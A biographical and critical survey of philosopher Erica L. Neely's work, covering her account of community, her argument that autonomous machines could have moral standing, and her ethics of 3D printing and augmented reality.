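# Erica L. Neely: career and work in the philosophy of technology

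## Education, appointments and early work on community, 1997 to 2012

Erica L. Neely is a philosopher at Ohio Northern University in Ada, Ohio. Her main fields are the philosophy of technology and computer ethics. Philosophers of technology study what tools and machines are and how they change their users' lives. Within that field, computer ethicists focus on computers and ask what designers, users and governments owe to one another and to bystanders. For example, in a post for LSE Blogs, the London School of Economics' blog platform, Neely asked whether it would be wrong to build an app that showed passers-by the religion of the people in each house.

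### Degrees and posts

Neely earned a B.A. in Mathematical Sciences from Oxford University in 1997, according to her profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. She then earned an M.A. in 2000 and a Ph.D. in 2005, both in philosophy, from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. She stayed at Illinois as a visiting lecturer until 2008, when she moved to Ohio Northern as an assistant professor. She became an associate professor there in 2015.

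None of Neely's public profiles gives the title or subject of her doctoral dissertation, so it is unclear what she worked on between her mathematics degree and her first published articles.

Her present rank is also uncertain. Her profile on The Conversation lists her as an associate professor, but it is undated and its newest publication is from 2015, so the listing may be many years old. A local news story, Ada Icon's *Erica Neely publishes paper on risks and ethical dilemmas of 3-D printing*, gives the same rank. It is also undated, but it reports on an article in the October 2016 edition of a journal. The author note under the LSE post also calls her an associate professor. The note is probably later than the news story, because the post draws on a paper that Ohio Northern University lists under 2018 in its online collection of faculty work. In June 2026 PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers,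 still placed Neely in Ada but gave no rank. She may have since become a full professor, which these sources would not show.

Academic philosophers in the United States usually list areas of specialisation, in which they do research, and areas of competence, which they are prepared to teach. On The Conversation, Neely's specialisations are philosophy of technology, computer ethics, social philosophy, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and philosophy of language. The competences are ethics, philosophy of mind, philosophy of mathematics and logic, and the other interests listed include aesthetics and philosophy of literature. Neely's PhilPeople entry is broadly similar but adds the ethics of artificial intelligence as an interest.

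A competence shows only what a philosopher could teach. None of these sources includes a course list for Neely, so her teaching at Illinois and Ohio Northern is undocumented beyond the job titles. Neely lists membership of the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, and of two specialist societies, the International Association for Computing and Philosophy and the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology. She holds that philosophers should engage with the general public, according to Philosophy 24/7's *Avatar*, the page for a podcast interview with her.

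### "Two Concepts of Community"

The same podcast page describes an interest in how new forms of online interaction bear on old questions about who people are and how they should treat one another. Neely's earliest article in the Ohio Northern collection, *Two Concepts of Community* (Neely, 2012), addresses one of those old questions and has little to do with computers. It examines the word "community", which philosophers rely on but seldom define. Philosophers of language appeal to linguistic communities to explain how words come to refer to things. Epistemologists study how testimony passes between people within a community, and political philosophers argue about what should happen when an individual clashes with a community. Neely argued that people often conflate two different ideas that the word is used for.

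The simpler idea is the descriptive concept. On this view a community is the set of all individuals who share some trait, and the trait can be any logical combination of properties. Neely imagines a Nowhere University that offers four modern language majors. The community of language majors, which she labels C_L, is then:

C_L = {x : x studies at Nowhere University, and x majors in French or German or Spanish or Italian}

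Nothing else about x matters. University records make this an easy case, but many traits are fuzzier. If being African-American is a matter of ancestry, it is unclear how many ancestors it takes and how close they must be. People also judge race by appearance, which does not match ancestry exactly. Neely treats this as a complication for the descriptive concept, not a refutation, since it may be hard to tell who satisfies a description even when it is clear what the concept requires.

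Neely is more concerned by the oddity that a person can belong to such a community without anyone knowing it, including that person. Membership depends only on whether the description is true, so a French major is in C_L even if most people think she is studying engineering. Neely admits in a note that someone in the administration must know, but this is only because of how majors work. People once used descriptive concepts of race in this way against those who passed as white, claiming that a black ancestor made them "really" black whatever others believed. The descriptive concept of community also implies that people can be wrong about their own membership. Yet people usually value communities for the bonds and communication between members, and those who don't know they belong to a group cannot bond or communicate with the others as fellow members.

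Membership can also be arbitrary. Under this concept, blue-eyed people over six feet tall who live in Chicago form a community because they share a description, though hardly anyone would want to call them one.

A description may also fail to pick out the communities philosophers talk about. "All native speakers of English" is too broad for a linguistic community, because English in the United States differs from English in England. Adding a place to the description helps only a little, since groups in the same place may have different dialects or slang. Speakers are a linguistic community mainly because they agree on how to use words, and agreement is a relation among people. Setting a threshold, such as knowing 3,000 words, would not help either, because whether someone speaks a language well enough to count depends in part on whether the other speakers accept that person as one of them.

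Neely's relational concept defines a community as a set of people together with a relation of recognition "defined on" that set, a phrase borrowed from mathematics. Recognition can run between members, as in a school clique. Being athletic may help a pupil join the athletic clique, but the pupil becomes a member only if enough existing members acknowledge them. How many is enough varies, and Neely expects the proportion to be larger in a tightly knit group. Most members of a big community never meet, so it may be enough that one member recognises a person and others recognise that member, which makes the community resemble a web.

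Recognition can also come from the person concerned, in which case the relation is between one person and the group as a whole. Someone who marries into a culture may absorb its traditions and eventually identify with it. Someone with Irish ancestors may not identify as Irish if the family has lived elsewhere for a long time.

The two concepts help to clarify some familiar disagreements. Neighbours who have never spoken may share only a stretch of land, but they look much more like a community if they come to recognise one another as allies against a shopping centre on the corner. Neely reads the argument over whether nations are communities in a similar way. Doubters point to the variety of beliefs and practices within any border. This variety counts against calling a nation a community merely because it is a collection of residents, but it does not settle whether national pride or common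 beliefs could make it one in the relational sense.

Neely tests whether identifying with a group is enough to make someone a member by considering a person who self-identifies as Christian but acknowledges none of the teachings of Jesus. Most Christians would not accept this person as one of them. One possible explanation for why the claim to membership fails is that the majority's refusal outweighs the person's own view. Neely is wary of this explanation because it would also let other people overrule someone's belief that he is gay, for example, simply by disagreeing. The other explanation is that the person does not fit the description of a Christian. That description has to be flexible because Christians disagree about a good deal, but some parts of it matter more than others, and this person does not meet even the most basic. On this second account, membership requires both fitting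 a description and standing in a relation to the group.

The second account is more attractive, but it does not fully resolve the worry about majorities. Somebody has to decide which parts of a description are basic, and the article does not say who. If the members decide, a majority could still exclude a person by changing the description. Christianity is a convenient example because its core is fairly easy to name. The core of a sexual or cultural identity is much more open to dispute, and Neely most wants to protect a person's own judgement in those cases.

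Neely tentatively concludes that most communities, perhaps all, have a descriptive part, and that membership also requires recognition by oneself or by others. Given the problems above, she doubts that a purely descriptive community exists, but she does not rule it out. She is equally doubtful about a purely relational one. If members' acknowledgment of each other were all there was to a group, she asks, "on what basis would I recognize your membership?" Requiring mutual concern might help, but it is not obvious why people with nothing in common would feel concern for one another. Past and future members pose another problem, because neither the dead nor the unborn can identify with a group now.

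### The tiger and the moral community

If recognition by others can be enough to make someone a member of a community, without any self-identification, then people could again be members without knowing it. Neely illustrates this problem with an example from the debate about animals, which relies on some terms that recur throughout her later work on machines.

The moral community consists of all beings whose treatment matters morally for their own sake. Its members have moral standing, so others may not harm or override them without a reason. If a tiger belongs to this community, it does not know that it does and probably could not learn it. Nobody thinks a tiger acts unethically when it mauls a human, although people would often condemn a human who attacked someone in similar circumstances. Neely attributes this difference partly to the fact that humans, unlike tigers, know how they may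 treat other members of the moral community.

Philosophers mark this difference with two terms that the 2012 article does not use. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe duties, while a moral agent can owe duties itself and bear responsibility for what it does. Most adult humans are both. A newborn child is only a moral patient, as is a tiger if it has moral standing.

Neely worries about people who become members of ordinary communities without knowing it. Membership usually brings obligations, and it seems potentially unfair to impose them on someone who never knew of them, just as it would be unfair to blame the tiger. She says "potentially" because some people could have worked out that others counted them as members, and nobody should escape an obligation by choosing not to notice it. Neely does not decide whether a member must know that she is one. The distinction between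 moral patients and agents removes part of the difficulty, at least for the moral community. Obligations fall only on agents, so it is not unfair for the tiger, as a moral patient, to belong without knowing it.

The moral community fits the relational concept awkwardly in another respect. A pupil whom every member of a clique rejects is not in the clique. But if everyone refused to accept that a tiger's suffering mattered, many philosophers would say that everyone was mistaken and that the tiger's standing had not changed. This suggests that membership in the moral community depends mainly on fitting a description, and that people can be right or wrong about who belongs. The 2012 article does not propose such a description. Neely proposed one in the next article on the subject, arguing that having interests is what counts and that some machines could have them.

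## The argument that some machines have moral standing, 2012 to 2014

In July 2012 the University of Birmingham hosted a congress in honour of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. One of its symposia, "The Machine Question", was about whether machines could be moral agents or moral patients. Neely contributed a five-page paper, "Machines and the Moral Community", to the symposium's proceedings (2012), which David Gunkel, Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance edited. Ohio Northern's online collection lists a preprint of the revised version, *Machines and the Moral Community* (Neely, 2013), under June 2013. The revised version came out in print in 2014, in a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology* on machine morality.

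Neely's position hardened between the two abstracts. In 2012 she wrote that the sentience criterion could be understood as respect for a being's interests and autonomy. A year later she called that criterion insufficient and wrote that the true criterion was interests. She ended the 2012 abstract by warning against repeating "the errors of colonialism". In the revision she changed this phrase to "past errors" and added a call for "moral generosity" towards intelligent machines. She also described autonomous machines as "moral patients" instead of "members of the moral community", and added a note that leaves open what would make a machine a moral agent.

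### From pain to interests

Both abstracts begin with a history of who has counted morally. Philosophers once reserved moral standing for rational beings, and white men used this criterion to rank women and non-white people below themselves. The criterion also risks excluding infants and fits badly with the degrees of rationality found in other animals. Many philosophers therefore adopted sentience as the criterion, which included animals but excluded tables and chairs. Someone who smashes a chair may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the chair. Neely found that people often put machines in the same category as chairs, on the grounds that nobody can "hurt" a machine.

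She answers with the example of people with congenital analgesia, who cannot feel physical pain. Deliberately stepping on such a person's foot without permission is still wrong, because it could damage the foot and it violates the person's wish to be left alone.

Neely argues that five ethical theories would all condemn the act. Utilitarians judge actions by the happiness and unhappiness they produce, and the victim's distress at being ignored will usually outweigh the aggressor's pleasure. She admits that a sadist might enjoy the act enough to outweigh that distress, but regards this as a weakness of utilitarianism. Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids using a rational being merely as a tool. Virtue ethicists and ethicists of care would both object to the aggressor's lack of compassion. Contractarians such as John Rawls ask which rules rational people would accept, and no rational person would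 agree to be mistreated for someone else's amusement.

None of these explanations relies on physical pain. Neely thinks they all involve disregard for the victim's interests. People have an interest in keeping their bodies intact enough to go on living, though other interests can outweigh it, as when a patient agrees to chemotherapy. They also have an interest in directing their own lives. Any self-aware being can want to continue existing and have ideas about how to live, so it has interests even if it feels no pain. Others then need a reason to act against its wishes, which means it has at least minimal moral standing.

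The example supports a weaker conclusion, because someone with congenital analgesia can still feel fear and humiliation, and the utilitarian verdict depends on that distress. Kant and the contractarians are concerned with rational beings, and the victim is one. The five theories' agreement about a human being who feels a great deal might not extend to a machine that feels nothing.

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, also ties moral status to interests but holds that only sentient beings have them. Sentience here covers every pleasant or unpleasant experience, including satisfaction and frustration. A car needs oil but has no interest in getting it, because a car cannot care what happens to itself. DeGrazia imagines a robot that is annoyed at getting a child to school late for the second time in a week. It would have interests, but only because caring about its job would bring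 it satisfaction or frustration. The person with congenital analgesia is clearly sentient under this broad definition, so Neely's example no longer counts against the sentience criterion.

Neely did consider a similar objection from Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo, who had a poster at the symposium and believed that machines cannot fare well or badly because they lack human feelings. Neely replied that harming the victim in the example would still be wrong if the victim also lacked emotions. She added that machines may well have emotions one day, since everyone was once certain that no machine would play chess. The first reply is better because it removes the distress that the original example left in place. But it weakens the agreement among the five theories, since a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain would have nothing left to count. The chess comparison is not very convincing, because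 anyone can check whether a machine wins at chess, while it is unclear what would show that it has an emotion.

Another of Neely's examples is a person in a persistent vegetative state. Taking pornographic photographs of this person would be wrong, even though the person would never know. This is a clearer case of harm without any bad experience. However, the photographs may be wrong because the patient once had feelings and wishes, and a machine that had never felt anything would have no such past.

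In a note, Neely accepts a point from John Basl's symposium paper that a being could have interests without consciousness if some things are good for it regardless of what it experiences. She therefore allows that there may be more moral patients than her argument covers. But according to DeGrazia, Basl thinks that plants and many other non-sentient beings have "teleo interests", roughly interests in the ends they are organised to pursue, and that these have no direct moral importance. If Basl is right, interests alone are not enough for moral standing, and Neely would have to specify which kinds of interests matter.

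### Machines that set their own goals

The argument so far applies only to self-aware machines. To find out whether intelligent machines would be self-aware, Neely borrows a definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. She then asks who chooses the goals.

If a machine's goals always come from outside, it just uses its resources to do what it is told. If it also isn't sentient, it has no wishes about its own existence, and Neely gives it the same moral status as tables and chairs, however capable it is. A machine that sets even some of its own goals has a degree of autonomy, which she defines as the ability to make one's own decisions free of outside control. She argues that setting goals for oneself requires some self-awareness, and that an autonomous machine therefore has interests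 and moral standing. Neely suspected that no such machine existed yet, though she thought drone technology was heading in that direction.

On this account, moral standing comes in degrees, as autonomy does. The more autonomous a machine is, the more others must respect its wishes. People could act as guardians for a less autonomous machine, as they do for children, and override its wishes more often, but they would still need just cause to harm it.

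Ruffo also doubted that a machine could deliberate, since any choice it made would result from its programming. Neely answers that upbringing, social pressure and brain chemistry influence human choices, and ethicists still think human autonomy worth preserving. A machine that learns from its interactions could fall anywhere on the scale, depending on how complex its programming is. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks programming rules out autonomy altogether, but it leaves open how much outside influence is too much.

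The step from goal-setting to self-awareness is harder to defend. "Setting goals for oneself" can mean choosing goals without being told to, or it can mean choosing goals for one's own life. Only the second clearly requires a concept of self. A warehouse robot could decide which shelf to restock by comparing stock levels, without representing itself. Neely's fallback is that autonomy might be enough for moral standing by itself because it is a good thing. But many things are good without being owed anything. Neely says that destroying the Vietnam Veterans Memorial would wrong the public and not the monument. She would therefore need some reason to think that a machine's autonomy matters for the machine's own sake.

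A more demanding definition of autonomy would make the inference safer. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen asks what would suffice to make an alien or a robot autonomous, and begins with the ability to determine one's behaviour through rational reflection. On some theories, this involves desires about one's own desires. (The "Neely 1974" Mogensen cites for this idea is a different author.) A being that reflects in this way probably has a concept of itself, but far fewer machines would qualify as autonomous than under Neely's definition.

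Recent AI systems are also hard to place in Neely's two categories. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) discusses tests in which Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found and exploited serious software vulnerabilities. In almost every case, the only human guidance was an initial request to look for one. People supplied the overall goal, and the model worked out the intermediate ones. If setting intermediate goals is enough for autonomy, then even a chess program is autonomous, because it picks targets on the way to checkmate. If it is not enough, a model could do months of expert work and still fall into the same category as a chair. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that such systems can pursue goals without continuous guidance, but do not credit them with autonomy in any deeper philosophical sense.

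### The argument for caution

It will often be hard to tell whether a machine is autonomous. Neely points out that people cannot prove that other humans have minds either, and rely on behaviour instead. She recommends doing the same with machines and extending moral standing to anything that acts enough like a human in a wide range of situations. She compares this to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot distinguish its conversation from a person's.

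Neely thinks wrongly denying a machine moral standing is worse than wrongly granting it, because the denial seriously wrongs the machine. Granting it by mistake limits an owner's rights over a piece of property, which she considers trivial in comparison.

The following numbers are invented and are not Neely's. Let p be the probability that a machine has moral standing, D the moral cost of denying standing to a machine that has it, and G the cost of granting standing to a machine that lacks it. The expected cost of denial is pD, and the expected cost of granting is (1 − p)G. Granting is better if:

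pD > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G / (D + G)

Suppose that D is 1,000 and G is 10. The threshold is then 10/1,010, or about 1%. If a machine has a 5% chance of having moral standing, denying it standing has an expected harm of 50 and granting it has an expected harm of 9.5, so granting is better. But suppose that G is also 1,000, perhaps because a hospital would have to spend money meant for patients on keeping old machines running. The threshold rises to 50%, and denial is now better, because its expected harm is still 50 while that of granting is 950.

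Neely's conclusion therefore depends on G being small, which her critics dispute. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it. Torrance ties moral status closely to conscious satisfaction and suffering, and thinks the question of whether the robot suffers has an objective answer. People who get it wrong could ignore real suffering, or waste resources protecting large numbers of robots that are not sentient. Neely acknowledges the concern about wasted resources in a note citing Torrance's symposium paper, and observes that Torrance also seems alert to the danger of denying rights to machines that deserve them. But her comparison between moral standing and property leaves out the people and animals who might go without if those resources went to machines. In later work, Howells-Whitaker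 and Lazar cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who considers both risks immense and recommends building only AI systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not.

In her symposium paper "Patiency Is Not a Virtue", Bryson argued that people choose what kinds of machines to build as well as how to treat them, and that they should avoid building machines that would be moral patients. Neely could accept this, since her 2012 paper is about what people would owe such machines once they existed and does not discuss whether anyone should create them.

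The behavioural test has also become less reliable since Neely proposed it. Large language models learn from human writing, much of it about what people want and fear. A model may say that it wants to continue existing because people write such things, whether or not it wants anything, so its words are weaker evidence of a desire than the same words from a human. In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, Shevlin (2021) argues that if a theory equates a morally relevant capacity with a specific behaviour, someone can build a trivial system that exhibits the behaviour and little else. Shevlin proposes asking instead whether a machine shares cognitive mechanisms with humans or animals that people already treat as moral patients. Danaher, who had earlier defended a behavioural test, responded to this proposal in *What Matters for Moral Status*.

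Shevlin was less hopeful in a later paper, *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*, which argues that the science of consciousness offers no clear criteria for settling these questions. Changes in public attitudes as people form closer relationships with AI will probably settle them, the paper argues, if anything does.

### Electricity, nationality and pay

Neely thinks that self-aware machines would at least have claims to self-preservation and autonomy, subject to the rights of others. She doubts that anyone can be much more specific until such machines exist. Some human rights are easy to adapt to machines. Machines might need electricity instead of food and water, and maintenance and repairs would take the place of medical care.

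The right to a nationality is more difficult. People usually get theirs from their parents or their place of birth, and Neely suggests a machine might get one from the place where somebody first switched it on. That wouldn't work for an entity that exists only as software and has no clear location. Neely believes these entities could have moral standing too. People can lose a limb and keep their sense of self, so she sees no reason identity should require a specific body.

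It is also unclear what self-preservation would mean for a machine, including whether a program survives if someone copies it and deletes the original. Copying also raises a question of consent, and Neely likens it to cloning a person without permission. To hold a machine legally responsible, courts would need to know whether and how they could punish it. Neely notes that the law already recognises some nonhuman persons, such as corporations, though she concedes that people disagree about whether this was a good precedent.

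Neely expected money to be the biggest obstacle to recognising machines' moral standing. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to be paid for work, and people rely on machines that work without pay. In the 2012 paper, she compared the likely financial pressure against recognising machines to the pressure against recognising African-Americans as full persons in the Confederate South.

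### Recognition and relations

Neely and most of her critics assume that a machine's moral standing depends on its own properties. Mark Coeckelbergh, whose paper comes directly after hers in the proceedings, questioned this, arguing that people may never agree on which properties matter or on which robots have them. He also argued that a theory based on properties is of little help with present-day robots, which lack those properties but which people still experience as more than machines. He proposed studying how robots appear to people and what relations develop between them, and developed this approach further in *The Moral Standing of Machines*.

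The difficulty with a relational view is that it seems to imply that a whole society cannot be wrong about moral standing. Torrance could say that a society which treated suffering robots as tools was mistaken. Coeckelbergh denies that all ways of seeing robots are equally good, but he then needs a standard beyond a society's own habits to tell better ways from worse.

The interests criterion is also in some tension with the weight that Neely gave to recognition in "Two Concepts of Community", since on that criterion a machine with interests has moral standing even if nobody recognises it. The machines paper refers to a "battle for recognition", but there Neely means getting people to acknowledge a standing that machines already have. She does not discuss the tension, and neither version of the paper lists "Two Concepts of Community" in its references.

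The dispute continues in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which revives the complaint that every established criterion requires access to a being's inner states. This is less of a problem for Neely, whose rule of caution is meant for cases where nobody has such access. Showler's *The Moral Status of Social Robots* (2024) cites Neely and tries to reconcile the two camps with a pragmatic approach.

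### Later use of the article

"Machines and the Moral Community" is much better known than Neely's other early work. An undated list on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, shows 32 citations for it and two each for her articles on 3D printing and augmented reality. Another undated list there shows 53 for Gunkel's article in the same special issue.

Shevlin cites Neely when discussing desires and autonomous behaviour as possible signs of moral patiency. He suggests that she would probably accept very broad notions of both, and worries that the resulting obligations would have little practical relevance. As evidence he quotes her phrase "a large expansion to the moral community". In the 2012 version, however, this phrase describes the earlier move from rationality to sentience, which brought in animals. Neely's proposal is narrower than Shevlin implies, because it excludes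 machines whose goals all come from outside. Shevlin's worry still has some force if a machine can count as autonomous just by choosing intermediate goals.

Other philosophers doubt that machines will ever be moral patients. Moosavi (2023), in *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?*, accepts that an intelligent machine could in principle be one but sees no good reason to believe that any will be. Moosavi starts by assuming that ordinary artefacts have no good of their own, and holds that a moral patient must at least have such a good.

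The idea that agency or desire might be enough for moral standing, without consciousness, has since become more common. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, list both as ways an AI system could be a moral patient without the capacity for consciousness. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) includes the satisfaction of desires and "robust agency" among the features that might matter besides conscious experience.

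Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further than Neely in one respect, arguing that an AI system with no experience of any kind could be a person and not only a moral patient. They draw on Rawls's view that persons have two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. This standard is much harder to meet than choosing some of one's own goals. A system would have to understand fair terms of cooperation, be moved by them, and have stable commitments over time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI systems meet this standard, and they expect future ones to meet it only if people deliberately design them to. Their bibliography covers much of the recent work on moral status without sentience, but it does not include Neely.

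## 3D printing and augmented reality, 2015 to 2019

After the machines paper, Neely turned to technologies whose own moral status is not in question. She wrote an article on 3D printing, then a paper on the duties of game designers, and then an article on augmented reality. Most rules about safety and property developed around physical goods that have a maker and a location. In the articles on 3D printing and augmented reality, Neely asks which of these rules still work when people can print goods from a file or attach digital content to somebody else's house.

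### Safety without factories

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital plan. Neely presented a paper on home printers at a computer ethics conference in Paris in 2014. The journal version, *The Risks of Revolution* (Neely 2015), came out online in September 2015 and in print in October 2016. By then, according to Ada Icon, people had viewed the conference version 6,400 times on the paper-sharing site Academia.edu and downloaded it 320 times.

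Using US law as her example, Neely argues that its safety rules assume centralised manufacturing. A company makes many copies of a product, inspectors can test finished ones, and the company can recall the rest if a fault emerges. Home printing removes that central point of control. Neely mentions spare parts as a promising use of 3D printers that faces this problem, since replacement parts must meet the relevant safety standards.

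Suppose a parent downloads a stranger's plan for a new high chair buckle, chooses a plastic and prints one copy. (The example is not Neely's.) A regulator would have no batch to sample and no company it could order to recall the buckle.

Neely accepts that the law can't regulate everything people do at home, and that an overambitious person may get hurt with a circular saw. But she argues that consumers still need protection because they cannot fully assess all the relevant risks. The buckle example supports her argument, since the parent can see whether the buckle closes but probably not whether it will hold when the child leans hard against it. The dangers of a saw are much easier to see, and they fall mostly on the person who chose to use it.

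Since regulators cannot inspect each printed object, Neely expects any regulation to apply to plans. Engineers already review the plans for a bridge thoroughly, but inspectors check most household goods only after they are made. She suggests that a neutral body such as Consumer Reports or Underwriters Laboratories could test plans, and notes the controversy over user ratings on Amazon. She also considers a rule against sharing uncertified plans, but suspects that people would still share them, less openly. She adds that one country could do little by itself, because a government can probably regulate only the sites hosted within its borders, and users can go to others. Neutzling quotes this passage in *From Consumers to Prosumers*.

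Even a certified plan would not guarantee a safe buckle, because some printers work to higher standards than others. Neely proposes certifying combinations, so that plan X meets the standard if someone prints it on printer Y. This is sensible but could require a great deal of testing. To take invented numbers, 100 buckle plans, 50 printers and four plastics would make 20,000 combinations. A testing body could start with the most popular ones, but home users could still choose others.

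Underwriters Laboratories, by then called UL, described certifying 3D printers under its equipment guidelines (UL 2017). This was a partial step, because certification gives buyers some information about the machine but does not cover what it prints, and the scheme excluded printers that people assemble from kits.

Later work suggests that the regulatory problem is still unsolved. Ogoh (2020), in *The Ethical Issues of Additive Manufacturing*, described a "policy vacuum" on responsible use of the technology. In May 2020, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a report, *Safety Concerns Associated with 3D Printing and 3D Printed Consumer Products*, which the commission had not reviewed or accepted. A paper for an engineering education conference, *Reconciling innovation and safety for additive manufacturing in academia* (2026), still found that safety standards "have not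 kept pace". That paper is about universities, which can supervise their printers, while households usually have nobody to do so.

Neutzling applies Neely's article to schools, using her division of the process into design, materials and printing. Schools cannot easily control which designs pupils find online, including designs for guns. But they may regain some control at the printing stage, for example by having an administrator approve each design first. This restores something like the inspection point that Neely thought home printing would remove, but only because the school owns the printer.

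### Copying ordinary things

The second half of the article is about intellectual property. The parent with the broken buckle could scan an intact one and print a copy. The copy may infringe a patent if the manufacturer holds one on the buckle. Otherwise the manufacturer usually has no claim, because copyright covers creative works and generally not useful objects.

Patents exist to protect what is innovative, and Neely argues that everything else is properly left unprotected. She therefore finds current intellectual property law ethically sufficient, although home printing creates a gap in safety law. She adds that new technology changes what counts as creative, so the line between protected and unprotected work could move even if the principle stays the same.

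She also seems to have thought that home copying was a limited threat. An undated page on George Mason University's website, *Legal and Ethical Issues*, quotes her as writing that companies are most likely to face unauthorised copying "from other companies". This is in slight tension with the safety argument. If enough people print at home to undermine safety regulation, they may also print enough copies to hurt manufacturers. Neely could reply that lost sales do not entitle a company to protection for something it did not invent, which is a good answer for the ordinary buckle but doesn't cover a patented one.

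Enforcement is also difficult. Neutzling cites the scholar Stefan Bechtold, who observes that holders of rights in 3D designs struggle to identify consumers who infringe them and may not want to sue their own customers. Patent law could therefore be fair in principle and still do little to stop home copying. Neely raises much the same problem about certified plans, so she has some reason to take it seriously for patents too.

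### Attaching content to a place

Augmented reality adds digital content to a user's experience of a physical place, and the content depends on where the user is. In *Augmented reality, augmented ethics* (Neely 2019), which appeared online in 2018, Neely asks who has the right to augment a particular space.

Ordinary ideas about property only partly apply to virtual goods and augmentations. It is normally wrong to take someone's pencil or coat it in grease so that they can't use it, though a teacher may confiscate it at the end of an exam. Players might not legally own the items they collect in an online game, since the company that runs the game sets the terms, but Neely thinks another player who takes one may still harm them. Augmentations add another complication because they are virtual but tied to a physical location that may belong to someone else, whereas a web page's content rarely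 depends on its address.

Neely divides the problem into four cases, depending on whether the space is private or public and whether the augmentations are spread across separate apps or form a single layer. Augmentations are mostly in separate apps now. A single layer would be seen by everyone using augmented reality, probably through glasses.

### Private property

If augmented reality has a single layer, Neely treats augmentations of private property like physical objects. In her post for LSE Business Review, she compares them to a sign supporting a political candidate that somebody sticks in her front yard. She may remove the sign, whether she supports a different candidate or just finds it ugly, because her use of her own property comes first. The same applies if the sign is virtual.

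Some owners would have weightier reasons, such as a hospital that might need to keep augmentations from distracting its surgeons. Neely accepts that the owner's right has limits, since the state may put road closure signs partly on private land. Owners could protect their property by putting a digital boundary around it ("geofencing"). Neely notes the lawyer Brian Wassom's suggestion that people might one day sell the physical and digital rights to a commercial space separately. Someone could then own a shop without controlling what appears on its virtual front.

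Owners have a much weaker case against augmentations that appear in separate apps. Niantic, the company behind Pokémon GO, can place a creature in Neely's yard without affecting another app that lists historical facts about the house. She therefore doubts that owners have a general right to prevent augmentations that don't interfere with their use of the property. But covering a house in virtual slurs would probably be wrong, and owners could also object if an augmentation enticed people to trespass.

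The difference between having a single augmented reality layer and having several apps is one of degree. Suppose a rival adds a false "closed" sign to a restaurant's door in an app that nine out of ten passers-by use. The owner loses nearly as much business as under a single layer, even though other apps exist. Neely's argument depends on how far an augmentation interferes with the owner's use of the property, and the number of apps is only a rough guide to that.

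Two of her hardest cases involve private property and separate apps. The first app shows the religion of the people in each house. Neely says it would clearly be unethical to create one to single out Jewish people. She leaves open whether it would be unethical to create one that simply records residents' religions, perhaps for a census, assuming nobody obtained the information unethically. Such an app would not necessarily invade their privacy, because a mezuzah by the front door already gives passers-by some reason to think that a family is Jewish.

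The comparison with the mezuzah is not entirely convincing. A family chooses to put up a mezuzah, but may not have chosen to be labelled in the app. The app also requires someone to compile a list of a whole neighbourhood's religions, which others could copy. Elsewhere in the article, Neely worries that combining augmented reality with facial recognition would erode people's anonymity in public. Labelling houses seems to raise a similar concern, even if each fact was already visible from the street.

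The second case is an app that superimposes explicit sexual images on a day care. Under a single layer, the owner could refuse them, since parents might stop sending their children, and Neely thinks standards of public indecency would probably rule them out too. With separate apps, the children would likely never see the images and the business would not necessarily suffer. An app for adults could also tell its users clearly what to expect and get their informed consent. Neely still finds the location inappropriate because it associates sex with small children, though she says the augmentation may not be causing "harm exactly".

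Property rights don't easily explain that reaction. If the owner can use the building as before and every viewer has consented, the usual grounds for objecting don't apply. Neely attributes the problem to the combination of content and place, but she doesn't give a general test for which combinations are unacceptable.

### Public property

Neely finds augmenting public space through separate apps the easiest of the four cases. She compares the apps to guidebooks, since Lonely Planet's guide to London does not stop Fodor's from publishing its own. She therefore considers most augmentation of this kind ethical, provided it doesn't unduly interfere with the intended use of the space.

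Pokémon GO failed this test at the Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington, which asked visitors in 2016 to stop playing because the game detracted from its sombre material. Niantic later made some changes. The example also shows that the behaviour of people using an augmentation can disrupt a place for others who never see it. Neely chose the museum over similar incidents in hospitals because players in hospitals were often using phones where they weren't allowed or entering restricted areas, which could be wrong regardless of what was on the screen.

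Neely leaves the case of public space with a single layer most open. If augmentations are like speech, people should largely be free to make them, just as the state cannot dictate what people talk about in Trafalgar Square, but if they are like graffiti, they are generally a nuisance that the state may erase. She expects some of each. Historical information seems closer to speech, and photographs of someone's genitals seem closer to graffiti. In her view, a label saying that a museum's café serves terrible coffee could be either, depending on the viewer.

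A shared layer could also become crowded, so Neely suggests that augmentations might expire after a while. This would help with clutter without anyone having to judge their content. She wonders whether some public art should stay free of even harmless additions, so that people can experience it without someone else's interpretation in front of them.

### Public discussion and later work

The LSE post presents the same four combinations to a general audience. Neely opens it with the museum and the religion app and leaves out most of the discussion of virtual goods. She notes that augmented reality is not strongly regulated and says that "maybe that should change", but does not propose a law.

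She also discussed the four cases with John Danaher on his podcast, in *#58 - Neely on Augmented Reality, Ethics and Property Rights*. They considered how augmented reality differs from imagination, which matters most for separate apps. Nobody wrongs a homeowner by imagining a monster in the garden, and an image that only one user can see may not be very different. They also asked whether the owner of a single shared layer would have to be regulated as a public utility. This bears on the choice between speech and graffiti, because a company that ran the only layer could delete the complaint about the café's coffee even if the state had no right to.

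Joy and O'Hagan (2025) tested some related intuitions in *Acceptance of an Augmented Society*. They cite Neely on the risk that people will harass others by attaching derogatory messages to their homes. Twelve participants in Glasgow used a phone app to place images around a computer lab, then rated how acceptable it would be to post five kinds of content in six kinds of location. Joy and O'Hagan told them to assume that the content would appear in a public, shared view and that whoever posted it did not own the space. This setup is close to Neely's single layer.

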